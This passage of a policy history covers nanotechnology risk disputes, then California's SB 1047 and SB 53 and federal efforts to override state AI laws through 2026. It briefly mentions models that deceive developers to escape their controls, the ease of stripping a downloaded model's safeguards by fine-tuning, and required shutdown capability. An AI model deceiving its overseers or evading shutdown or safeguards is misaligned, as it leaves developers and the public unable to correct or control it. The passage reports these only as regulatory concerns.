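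The early results gave some grounds for concern. Scientific American's *Nanotech* described three experiments that researchers presented in 2003. Chiu-wing Lam of the Johnson Space Center and colleagues put carbon nanotubes into the windpipes of mice and found inflammation and dead tissue, which were worse at higher doses. David Warheit of DuPont found less harm in rats. About 15% died within a day, but they had suffocated on clumps of nanotubes, and inflammation in the survivors lasted only a week. Günter Oberdörster of the University of Rochester had rats breathe particles of the plastic in Teflon. Particles 20 nanometres wide killed most of the animals within four hours, while those wider than 130 nanometres did much less damage. The nanotube experiments bypassed normal breathing, so they were weak evidence about the risk to factory workers, and all three teams' results were preliminary.

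### How the promoters answered ETC

Roco called ETC "nonscientific" and "a group that fights against technology." Reynolds said that a moratorium on molecular manufacturing was like one on faster-than-light travel, since nobody was doing it anyway. Drexler's sympathizers did not side with ETC either. Both groups criticized the Alliance, but they wanted nearly opposite things. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) agreed that the whole world should share the benefits but warned that a ban would push research underground.

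Modzelewski was harshest about Greenpeace, which published its own report on nanotechnology in July 2003. He called it "industrial terrorism" and "a great way to raise new funds". Lovy thought the report contained some sound advice for the industry, and he replied in *Nanotechnology industry takes Greenpeace's bait* (2003) that Modzelewski's outburst fitted Greenpeace's view of business perfectly.

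The remark about funds was partly fair. Greenpeace depends on donations, which an alarming campaign can attract, and as an international organization with millions of supporters it was much richer than a new trade association. ETC was not, and its whole budget was tiny compared with the $849 million that the federal initiative was due to receive in 2004. Most of that money paid for laboratories rather than publicity, so it shows which side most governments supported but not how widely each side could publicize its views.

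Some promoters thought the insults were a mistake. Kevin Ausman, of a federally funded centre at Rice University that studied nanotechnology's environmental effects, disliked ETC's science-fiction warnings but credited it with being the first nonscientific group to take up the toxicity of nanomaterials. The centre's director, Vicki Colvin, drew a lesson from Monsanto, which had talked freely with ETC at first and then stopped. She said this had made the company look sinister (Phillips, 2003, *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*).

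### The Royal Society and federal safety research

In Britain, Prince Charles reportedly asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to discuss nanotechnology. In June 2003 the government commissioned a study from the society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. In their July 2004 report, the two academies saw no case for a moratorium and treated self-replicating machines as too remote to need regulation, but they shared ETC's concern about loose nanoparticles. They recommended that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, that manufacturers include them on ingredient lists, and that factories and laboratories handle them as hazardous until tests showed otherwise.

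The American act also provided for research on risk and social effects. It required both a programme to identify ethical, legal and environmental concerns and public discussions, such as citizens' panels. The political scientist Langdon Winner had proposed such panels at a House Science Committee hearing in April 2003. Representative Chris Bell of Texas proposed an amendment to the House bill that would have specifically required toxicological research, but it failed.

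Money for safety research started small. Of the roughly $3.7 billion that the act authorized for five agencies over four years, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to receive about $25 million, or less than 1%, though other agencies could also pay for toxicology. *Environmental risks of nanotechnology* (Dunphy Guzman, 2006) found that federal environmental research on nanotechnology between 2000 and 2004 was limited and focused more on environmental benefits than on risks. Colvin had suggested spending 3% to 5% of the research budget on environmental effects, and at another time about 10%. Federal spending on health and environmental research rose from about $35 million in 2005 to roughly $90 million in 2010, close to 5% of the initiative's budget. In 2005 the National Science Foundation also funded two university centres, in Arizona and California, to study nanotechnology's place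 in society.

ETC and Greenpeace probably deserve some credit for the research on social effects, and the memory of GM food probably helped, but Colvin and other scientists who wanted the research for their own reasons probably deserve some credit too. Congress had included this research in drafts that were circulating before *The Big Down* appeared. In a blog post, Lovy (2004) called Mooney's complaint that governments were a decade late "a reasonable point".

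### Voluntary schemes in America

American regulators first relied on voluntary action by companies. DuPont and the environmental group Environmental Defense wrote a "Nano Risk Framework", published in draft in February 2007 and in final form that June. A company using it would describe a material and its uses, trace it from manufacture to disposal, evaluate the risks at each stage, decide how to control them, record the decision, and review it when new evidence appeared. DuPont tested the procedure on some of its products.

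A coalition of unions and environmental groups, including ETC, refused to comment on the framework's details. "We reject outright the proposed voluntary framework as fundamentally flawed," it wrote in a statement reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Environmental groups dispute about nanotechnology*. The coalition objected that a company and one friendly group were doing a job that belonged to government and the public. Some advocates also feared that industry would use the framework to prevent binding rules, according to The NewStandard.

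That fear was reasonable, but the framework was more serious than the coalition acknowledged. It was public, and both sponsors had put their names on it. Companies that followed it had to provide more information than American law then required, though a careless company could ignore it.

In January 2008 the EPA opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which invited companies to submit what they knew about the nanomaterials they made, imported or used. By December, 29 companies and trade associations had sent information on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to help develop new test data. The EPA estimated that the submissions left out about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market. A similar British scheme collected 13 submissions in two years.

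Companies had reasons other than hiding a danger to stay out of the voluntary programme. Many were small, reporting took time, and a firm that volunteered might attract questions that its silent competitors avoided. But because of these incentives, regulators could not learn from the programme which materials people were exposed to. The EPA did have some compulsory powers, and from 2008 it told makers of carbon nanotubes that many of their products counted as new chemicals, which they had to report to the agency before production. A general rule requiring companies to report existing information on nanoscale materials took effect only in August 2017, more than nine years after the voluntary programme opened.

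### Mandatory rules in the European Union

European legislators moved earlier and went further. In 2009 the European Parliament called for applying the principle of "no data, no market" to nanomaterials. That year it also passed a cosmetics law that since July 2013 has required manufacturers to print "nano" in brackets after any nanomaterial in the list of ingredients. A similar rule for food followed in December 2014. Since January 2020 companies that register chemicals in the EU have also had to supply specific information about any nanoscale forms.

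In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring, from food. The European Food Safety Authority had concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. One reason for the concern was that some of the particles are nano-sized. American regulators still allowed the additive at the time.

None of this was the moratorium that ETC had sought, and companies kept selling nanomaterials. The European rules are closer to what the Royal Society recommended in 2004. They gave shoppers the kind of information that American food companies were spending millions to keep off GM products, but they did not lead to anything like the supermarkets' retreat from GM ingredients.

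### Why no GM-style backlash followed

Many promoters attributed the public's calm about nanotechnology to early engagement with critics. European industry leaders invited Greenpeace to speak at a business congress in Munich in 2004, and delegates agreed that working with environmental groups might be wiser than fighting them, according to Chemistry World. American companies paid for a new International Council on Nanotechnology, but the three environmental representatives it invited all declined to join, partly because of the industry funding, Nanotechnology Now reported. These efforts may have improved relations among participants, but they cannot explain the calm among the wider public, because about two-thirds of people in American polls between 2006 and 2009 said they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

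Public relations firms involved in the GM dispute also moved into nanotechnology. Grimshaw (2005), in *Flies around the honeypot*, reported that the British firm Lexington had served as secretariat for a new Nanotechnology Association, which a veteran of a GM industry body had apparently set up. Grimshaw, who wrote for a group critical of corporations, could find almost nothing it had done since its launch.

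The products explain more. People mostly met nanomaterials in sunscreen, sports equipment and electronics, and as Smalley told Phillips, "we're not advising that you eat nanotech stuff". Some products also obviously benefited buyers, such as a sunscreen that left no white film, whereas the gains from GM soybeans had gone mainly to farmers and seed companies. No single company dominated nanotechnology as Monsanto dominated GM seeds. Schurman's explanation of the GM fight depended on a few supermarket chains that could remove an ingredient from thousands of foods, and campaigners against nanotechnology had no comparable buyers to press.

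There were also few safety scares. The best-known began in March 2006, when about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and several went to hospital. ETC renewed its call for a moratorium, but German authorities then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused asbestos-like damage. This was a more serious warning, but it applied mainly to workers who handled loose fibres, and it led to laboratory precautions and more research instead of a boycott.

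Nanotechnology also turned out less dramatic than either side had expected. The Sceptical Chymist's *ACS* summarized a talk in which Mike Holman of the consultancy Lux Research described it as a way of making incremental improvements to existing products. Assemblers were never built, so grey goo remained fictional. But nanoparticles did spread through consumer goods, so disappointment with Drexler's vision cannot explain why ETC's more practical warnings about toxicity failed to catch on.

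The Alliance's campaign against Drexler probably had little influence on the outcome. It affected a clause in a statute and the reputation of a small group of technologists, and most of the public had never heard of the clause or the technologists.

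## Accelerationists and the defeat of California's AI safety bill

AI safety advocates, who want rules or research to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, gained influence quickly in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their opponents were organizing too, and in 2024 the two sides fought over a California bill, SB 1047.

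### Effective accelerationism

Accelerationists believe that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, began on Twitter and in online newsletters in 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Effective altruist donors had paid for much of the research on AI risk. The best-known founder of e/acc posted as "Beff Jezos". In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and started an AI hardware company, Extropic. His followers called their opponents "doomers" and "decels".

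The movement reached a much larger audience through Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists Verdon's pseudonym first among its "patron saints". It also lists enemies, which Andreessen described as bad ideas rather than bad people, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until it is shown to be safe. Andreessen called techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one, but Meyer (2023) disputed this in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

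Andreessen's most serious argument was that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that better medicine could prevent. If advanced AI would prevent even 10 million of those deaths a year, delaying it by one year would mean 10 million more deaths. Regulators would feel little pressure to count these deaths because nobody could name the victims, but everyone would blame regulators for an accident. Andreessen's example was nuclear power, which he thought excessive caution had held back, doing great harm. He added that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, so the public loses far more from a delay than the companies do.

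The main reply is that this arithmetic is right but leaves out the lives a delay might save. If the same year of delay cut the risk of human extinction by one-eighth of a percentage point, it would save 10 million of the world's 8 billion people on average, as many as would die because of it. Accelerationists can reasonably object that nobody knows these probabilities, or that delay would only help authoritarian rivals without lowering the risk. But these objections are about how dangerous AI is, which the manifesto barely discusses. The argument also depends on how long a particular rule would delay AI. A moratorium on training and a requirement to publish a safety plan are both "deceleration", but they would not lead to the same number of deaths.

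### Believers and companies

In an essay four months before the manifesto, Andreessen had divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The terms come from Prohibition, which Baptists wanted for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted because it raised the price of illegal alcohol. He thought people who sincerely feared AI were helping executives who wanted rules to keep out competitors.

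The same distinction applies to opponents of regulation. Many e/acc followers had no money at stake, while Google and OpenAI had a great deal but did not share the movement's views. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the statement on extinction. Andreessen was both a believer and an investor in AI start-ups. The two groups could work towards the same result in California without agreeing about the future of humanity, because the AI safety bill gave believers something definite to oppose and would have imposed new duties on companies.

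### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The version that legislators passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, if the computing power cost over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning, or further training, one of these models at a cost of over $10 million. The most advanced models then had used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators.

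The bill dealt with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, or from a model's conduct, under little human oversight, that would be a crime if a person did it. A final clause added other harms of similar severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies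 that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the first penalty could be at most $10 million.

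### Who fought over it

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, led the investors' opposition. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill. In a public letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature" and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Several Democratic members of Congress from California objected, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna.

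The academic opponents included Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, and Yann LeCun, who was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Li argued that the bill would harm open-source and academic research. She had recently co-founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which is a reason to check her argument, though many researchers without such ties agreed with her.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Other supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

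The bill's supporters also had wealthy backers and commercial ties. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given the Center for AI Safety several million dollars. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. He gave up his stake after critics pointed out that mandatory audits could bring the company business.

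No public record shows what either side spent on SB 1047. California requires organizations that lobby to report their total spending each quarter and list the bills involved, but not to report how much they spent on each one. A company like Google lobbies on dozens of bills at once, so its total is a poor guide to what it spent on SB 1047.

Both sides paid for polls and got the answers they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% support and 46% opposition after telling people that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The Center for AI Safety's poll found 77% support for a proposal to make companies test for catastrophes such as a shutdown of the power grid. Few respondents could have known much about the bill beyond what the pollsters had just told them.

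### The claims and the text

Some investors told start-up founders that the bill could send developers to jail. Early versions did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly lied to the state could have faced prison. But misjudging a model's risks or failing to foresee a criminal's misuse of it would not have been perjury. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, and the amended bill created no new crimes.

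Opponents also said the bill would ban open models, which anyone can download and modify, though it contained no such ban. The objection came partly from the shutdown requirement, since developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The final text limited this requirement to models the developer controlled.

The bill still posed a problem for open developers. A user can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning, but the bill held the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over versions that others had spent less than $10 million modifying. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June that GPT-4's training had reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while about 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour. It doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against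 that much further training. If Meta had built a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it might have been able to sell access to the model lawfully but not to publish it. Supporters thought this was right, but it seriously restricted open release.

A third claim was that the bill would crush start-ups. Hardly any start-up spends $100 million on computing power for one model, so the bill would have directly regulated almost none of them. But many built products on Meta's free models and would have suffered if Meta had stopped releasing them.

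The committee also denied in its analysis that the bill created a licensing regime, but the version it was recommending came close to one. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The final bill replaced this with the yearly audit. The California Chamber of Commerce had found another real flaw in an earlier draft, which let developers claim an exemption for a harmless model only before training it, when there was nothing to test. The committee agreed and removed the exemption.

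### Anthropic and the August amendments

Anthropic, a developer that had a safety policy like the one the bill required, told legislators in July that it would support the bill only if they amended it. Anthropic (2024) argued that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to dictate methods and penalize companies before any harm occurred. The company had found its own policy ambiguous in many places when first using it for a product launch. It wanted companies to write and publish their own plans, the state to punish lies about those plans, and developers to share liability for any catastrophe that a poor plan had contributed to.

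Wiener accepted many of the requests on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Penalties would apply only after harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The amendments also introduced the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Dropping the division was a limited concession, because the amendments gave its main duties to an existing agency and expanded the board supervising the work from five members to nine.

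Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. For example, it had asked for 15 days to report incidents, but the limit remained 72 hours. On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was about halfway to its proposal and that the benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who also opposed the bill, welcomed the added flexibility but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill worked.

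The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments had weakened the bill, so the campaign against it may have moved some votes there. But the campaign had failed to stop the bill in the legislature, and only the governor could still block it.

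### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was that it selected models by their cost and computing power rather than by the risks of their actual use. Newsom (2024) warned that this might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even when they performed basic tasks, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing.

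The point about cost was good. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and reported spending less than $6 million on computing power for the model's final training run. SB 1047 would have let a state agency lower the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. The objection about basic tasks was weaker, because a general-purpose model that drafts emails may also be able to help with a cyberattack.

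Newsom's veto message did not mention jail or open models, which investors had stressed in their objections. He rejected the argument that California should leave AI regulation to the federal government and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. If he wanted a bill that covered smaller models, it would also have covered more start-ups, which many opponents had said they feared.

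It is therefore hard to say how much the campaign influenced him. Two weeks earlier he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, which was the opponents' argument. He also often vetoed bills, and he had his own reasons to protect an industry that paid a large share of the state's taxes. Overriding the veto required two-thirds of each house, but the bill had passed the Assembly six votes short of that, and legislators had not overridden any governor since 1980.

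### What came back in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other academics to help the state develop rules. Their report recommended more transparency from developers, and Wiener used it to write a new bill, SB 53. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also supported the new bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the vetoed bill with the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

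| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and companies | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 calculations; the main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or a model's crimes, or similar harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
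| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care; published with redactions | Company chooses its own methods, publishes them and must follow them |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement, but the plan must describe any use of outside assessors |
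| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Risks from a company's internal use | Developer must assess the model first | Regular summaries to the state's emergency office |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, and some contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for managing safety risks |
| Computing providers | Must identify large customers | No requirement |
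| Largest penalty | 10% of computing costs, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |
| State oversight | Nine-member board; an agency updates the computing threshold | No board; a department recommends changes to the legislature |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and the outside audits that might have shown whether the company's safety plan worked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, wrote in the newsletter thezvi that the bill mostly asked companies to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it", a description that fits SB 53 better.

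The new law is stricter than SB 1047 in a few places. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published plan even if nobody is hurt, whereas the old bill's penalties for developers required harm or an imminent threat. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. But a $1 million fine is tiny for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the law relies mainly on publicity and on employees willing to report problems.

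Much of SB 53 resembles what Anthropic requested in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline and the freedom to choose safety methods. It omits Anthropic's proposal to make developers share liability for a catastrophe if their safety plans fell short. Ordinary negligence law still applies, but the statute does not require courts to consider the quality of a company's plan.

Within two years, some of what the campaign had removed was being discussed again. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems. SB 53 also has a preemption clause that overrides any city or county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025. By then the industry was asking Congress to override state rules in the same way, and Andreessen Horowitz was helping to fund a new group of super PACs, Leading the Future.

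## The campaign to override state AI laws

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, AI companies and investors had spent months asking the federal government to override state AI laws. In March, OpenAI urged the White House to exempt companies from state rules if they volunteered to work with federal evaluators. Since then, Congress has considered several versions of an override, and President Trump has tried to do part of this by executive order.

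### The case for one national rule

A developer that sells one AI model in every state cannot easily train a separate version for each, so the strictest state's rules can end up applying to people who never voted for the legislators who wrote them. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Most failed, but a small company still had to find out which of the others applied to it. Supporters of an override also argued that conflicting rules would slow American companies down and help China.

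Some opponents of the proposed overrides still wanted a federal law. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that no state can match the federal government's ability to write and enforce detailed technical rules. To show what happens without a federal law, Bullock described how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. In Bullock's account, officials were improvising with powers not designed for AI, and Anthropic had no due process.

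The complaint about fifty different rulebooks is weaker for catastrophic risk than for other subjects. Bullock notes that the transparency rules New York and Illinois adopted are nearly identical to California's. States differ much more over chatbots for children, hiring software and training data.

The main objection to an override is that Congress might remove the state rules without replacing them. In 2016 food companies had to accept a weak federal label in exchange for blocking Vermont's, but AI companies first asked for an override with no federal rules attached. Such an override would also have given them less reason to help pass a federal law later.

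### Supporters and opponents

The 2025 proposal was the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted an override, as did INCOMPAS, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

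The opponents included many Republicans. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states objected to the moratorium in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the governors' letter, which praised the rest of Trump's budget bill but said the moratorium would "undo all the work states have done" to protect people from misuse of AI (Republican governors, 2025). Many of their states had passed AI laws, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). State officials also had an interest in keeping their power to make laws, whatever they thought about AI.

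AI companies disagreed about the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times in June 2025 that it was too blunt, and called for a federal transparency standard instead.

The proposals changed a good deal in 17 months:

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | Nearly all laws written specifically for AI, for ten years | None |
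| June 2025 | First Senate version | The same laws, in states that wanted extra broadband money | None |
| December 2025 | Executive order | None directly; it threatened states with lawsuits and loss of funding | None that bound developers at once |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports and licensed auditors |
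| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Laws on the catastrophic risks that the bill itself covers | Similar duties, under a new Commerce Department official |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Some state laws, in wording the company promised to rewrite | Unlicensed evaluators; a power to block models through the courts |

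### The 2025 moratorium

The House passed its version, a moratorium on making and enforcing state AI rules, in May 2025 as part of the budget bill. Republicans used the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions in a budget bill that are mainly about something other than the budget.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore changed the moratorium so that states would have to stop regulating AI to remain eligible for additional funds from a federal broadband programme. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this change.

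Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was harder to satisfy. Her state had passed a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices, and she also worried about the moratorium's effect on child safety and privacy laws. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some kinds of law, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*.

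On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The count exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz, who had promoted the measure for weeks, voted to strike it. Once the deal had failed, its supporters had little to gain by voting for a measure that was going to lose and that governors of their own party disliked. Even so, with Republicans in control of both chambers, the companies had failed to win a simple majority for an override that offered nothing in return.

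Blackburn released her own draft in March 2026, which combined an override with online protections for children. This suggests she meant what she said about the order in which Congress should act.

### Trump's executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders considered adding an override to the annual defence bill. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) organized a letter to the leaders of both parties strongly opposing this way of reviving the moratorium, and the Republican leaders dropped the idea. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December.

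Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband funding. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways federal rules might override state ones. Trump's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would leave state child safety laws in place.

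The order singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described the state as the test case. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the law. The Colorado legislature then replaced the law with milder requirements. The order may have hastened this retreat, which had already begun. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law with reservations in 2024, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025, months before the order.

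In March 2026, the advisers proposed that Congress override state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens" and adopt a minimally burdensome national standard, while leaving states some of their authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

The administration soon became more worried about AI itself. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. By early June Trump had signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. It did not override state laws either.

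### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on an override. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the news about Mythos had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

The draft would have required companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, much as SB 53 does. The penalty could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year and the power to license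 outside auditors, revoke their licences and write rules on conflicts of interest.

Bullock called this the best federal framework anyone had yet proposed but found a gap in its audit rules. The centre could punish a company for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but it was unclear whether the centre could act if the auditor found the company's safety measures inadequate.

The draft's override, which caused more trouble, covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but not laws on how people use one. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. It also acknowledged that California would lose a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law firm DLA Piper agreed in *Unpacking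 the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override the three frontier laws.

Bullock thought courts would read the clause more broadly than its sponsors did, because judges usually look at what a state law does and not only at its wording. For example, when federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, California banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses. Similarly, if a state required companies that run chatbots to protect children, and they could comply only by retraining the model, a court could treat the law as regulating development. Bullock also expected the override to block stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the clause.

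Safety groups opposed it too. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake". A few days before the sponsors published the draft, his group began running ads in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". That description fitted the 2025 moratorium better than the draft, which had its own safety rules and let states keep regulating the use of AI.

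Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the bill over seven weeks. They introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four other members from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new version would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks it addressed. States would keep authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing.

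The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, also praised the narrower override and the strong auditing provisions in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Trahan's office chose which endorsements to publish, but Public Knowledge had changed its position publicly and given a reason. The act would presumably still override the three state frontier laws, because they deal with catastrophic risk.

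### The Senate talks and Anthropic's bill

Cruz was by then negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) recounts the terms, which Reuters reported in September 2026. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

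This was a large change from the moratorium that Cruz had promoted 15 months earlier. It also went further than SB 1047, which had let developers judge whether a model was safe to release. But the negotiators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, publicly raised concerns. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected a "rocky road ahead" for a bill that was still the most likely to advance that year.

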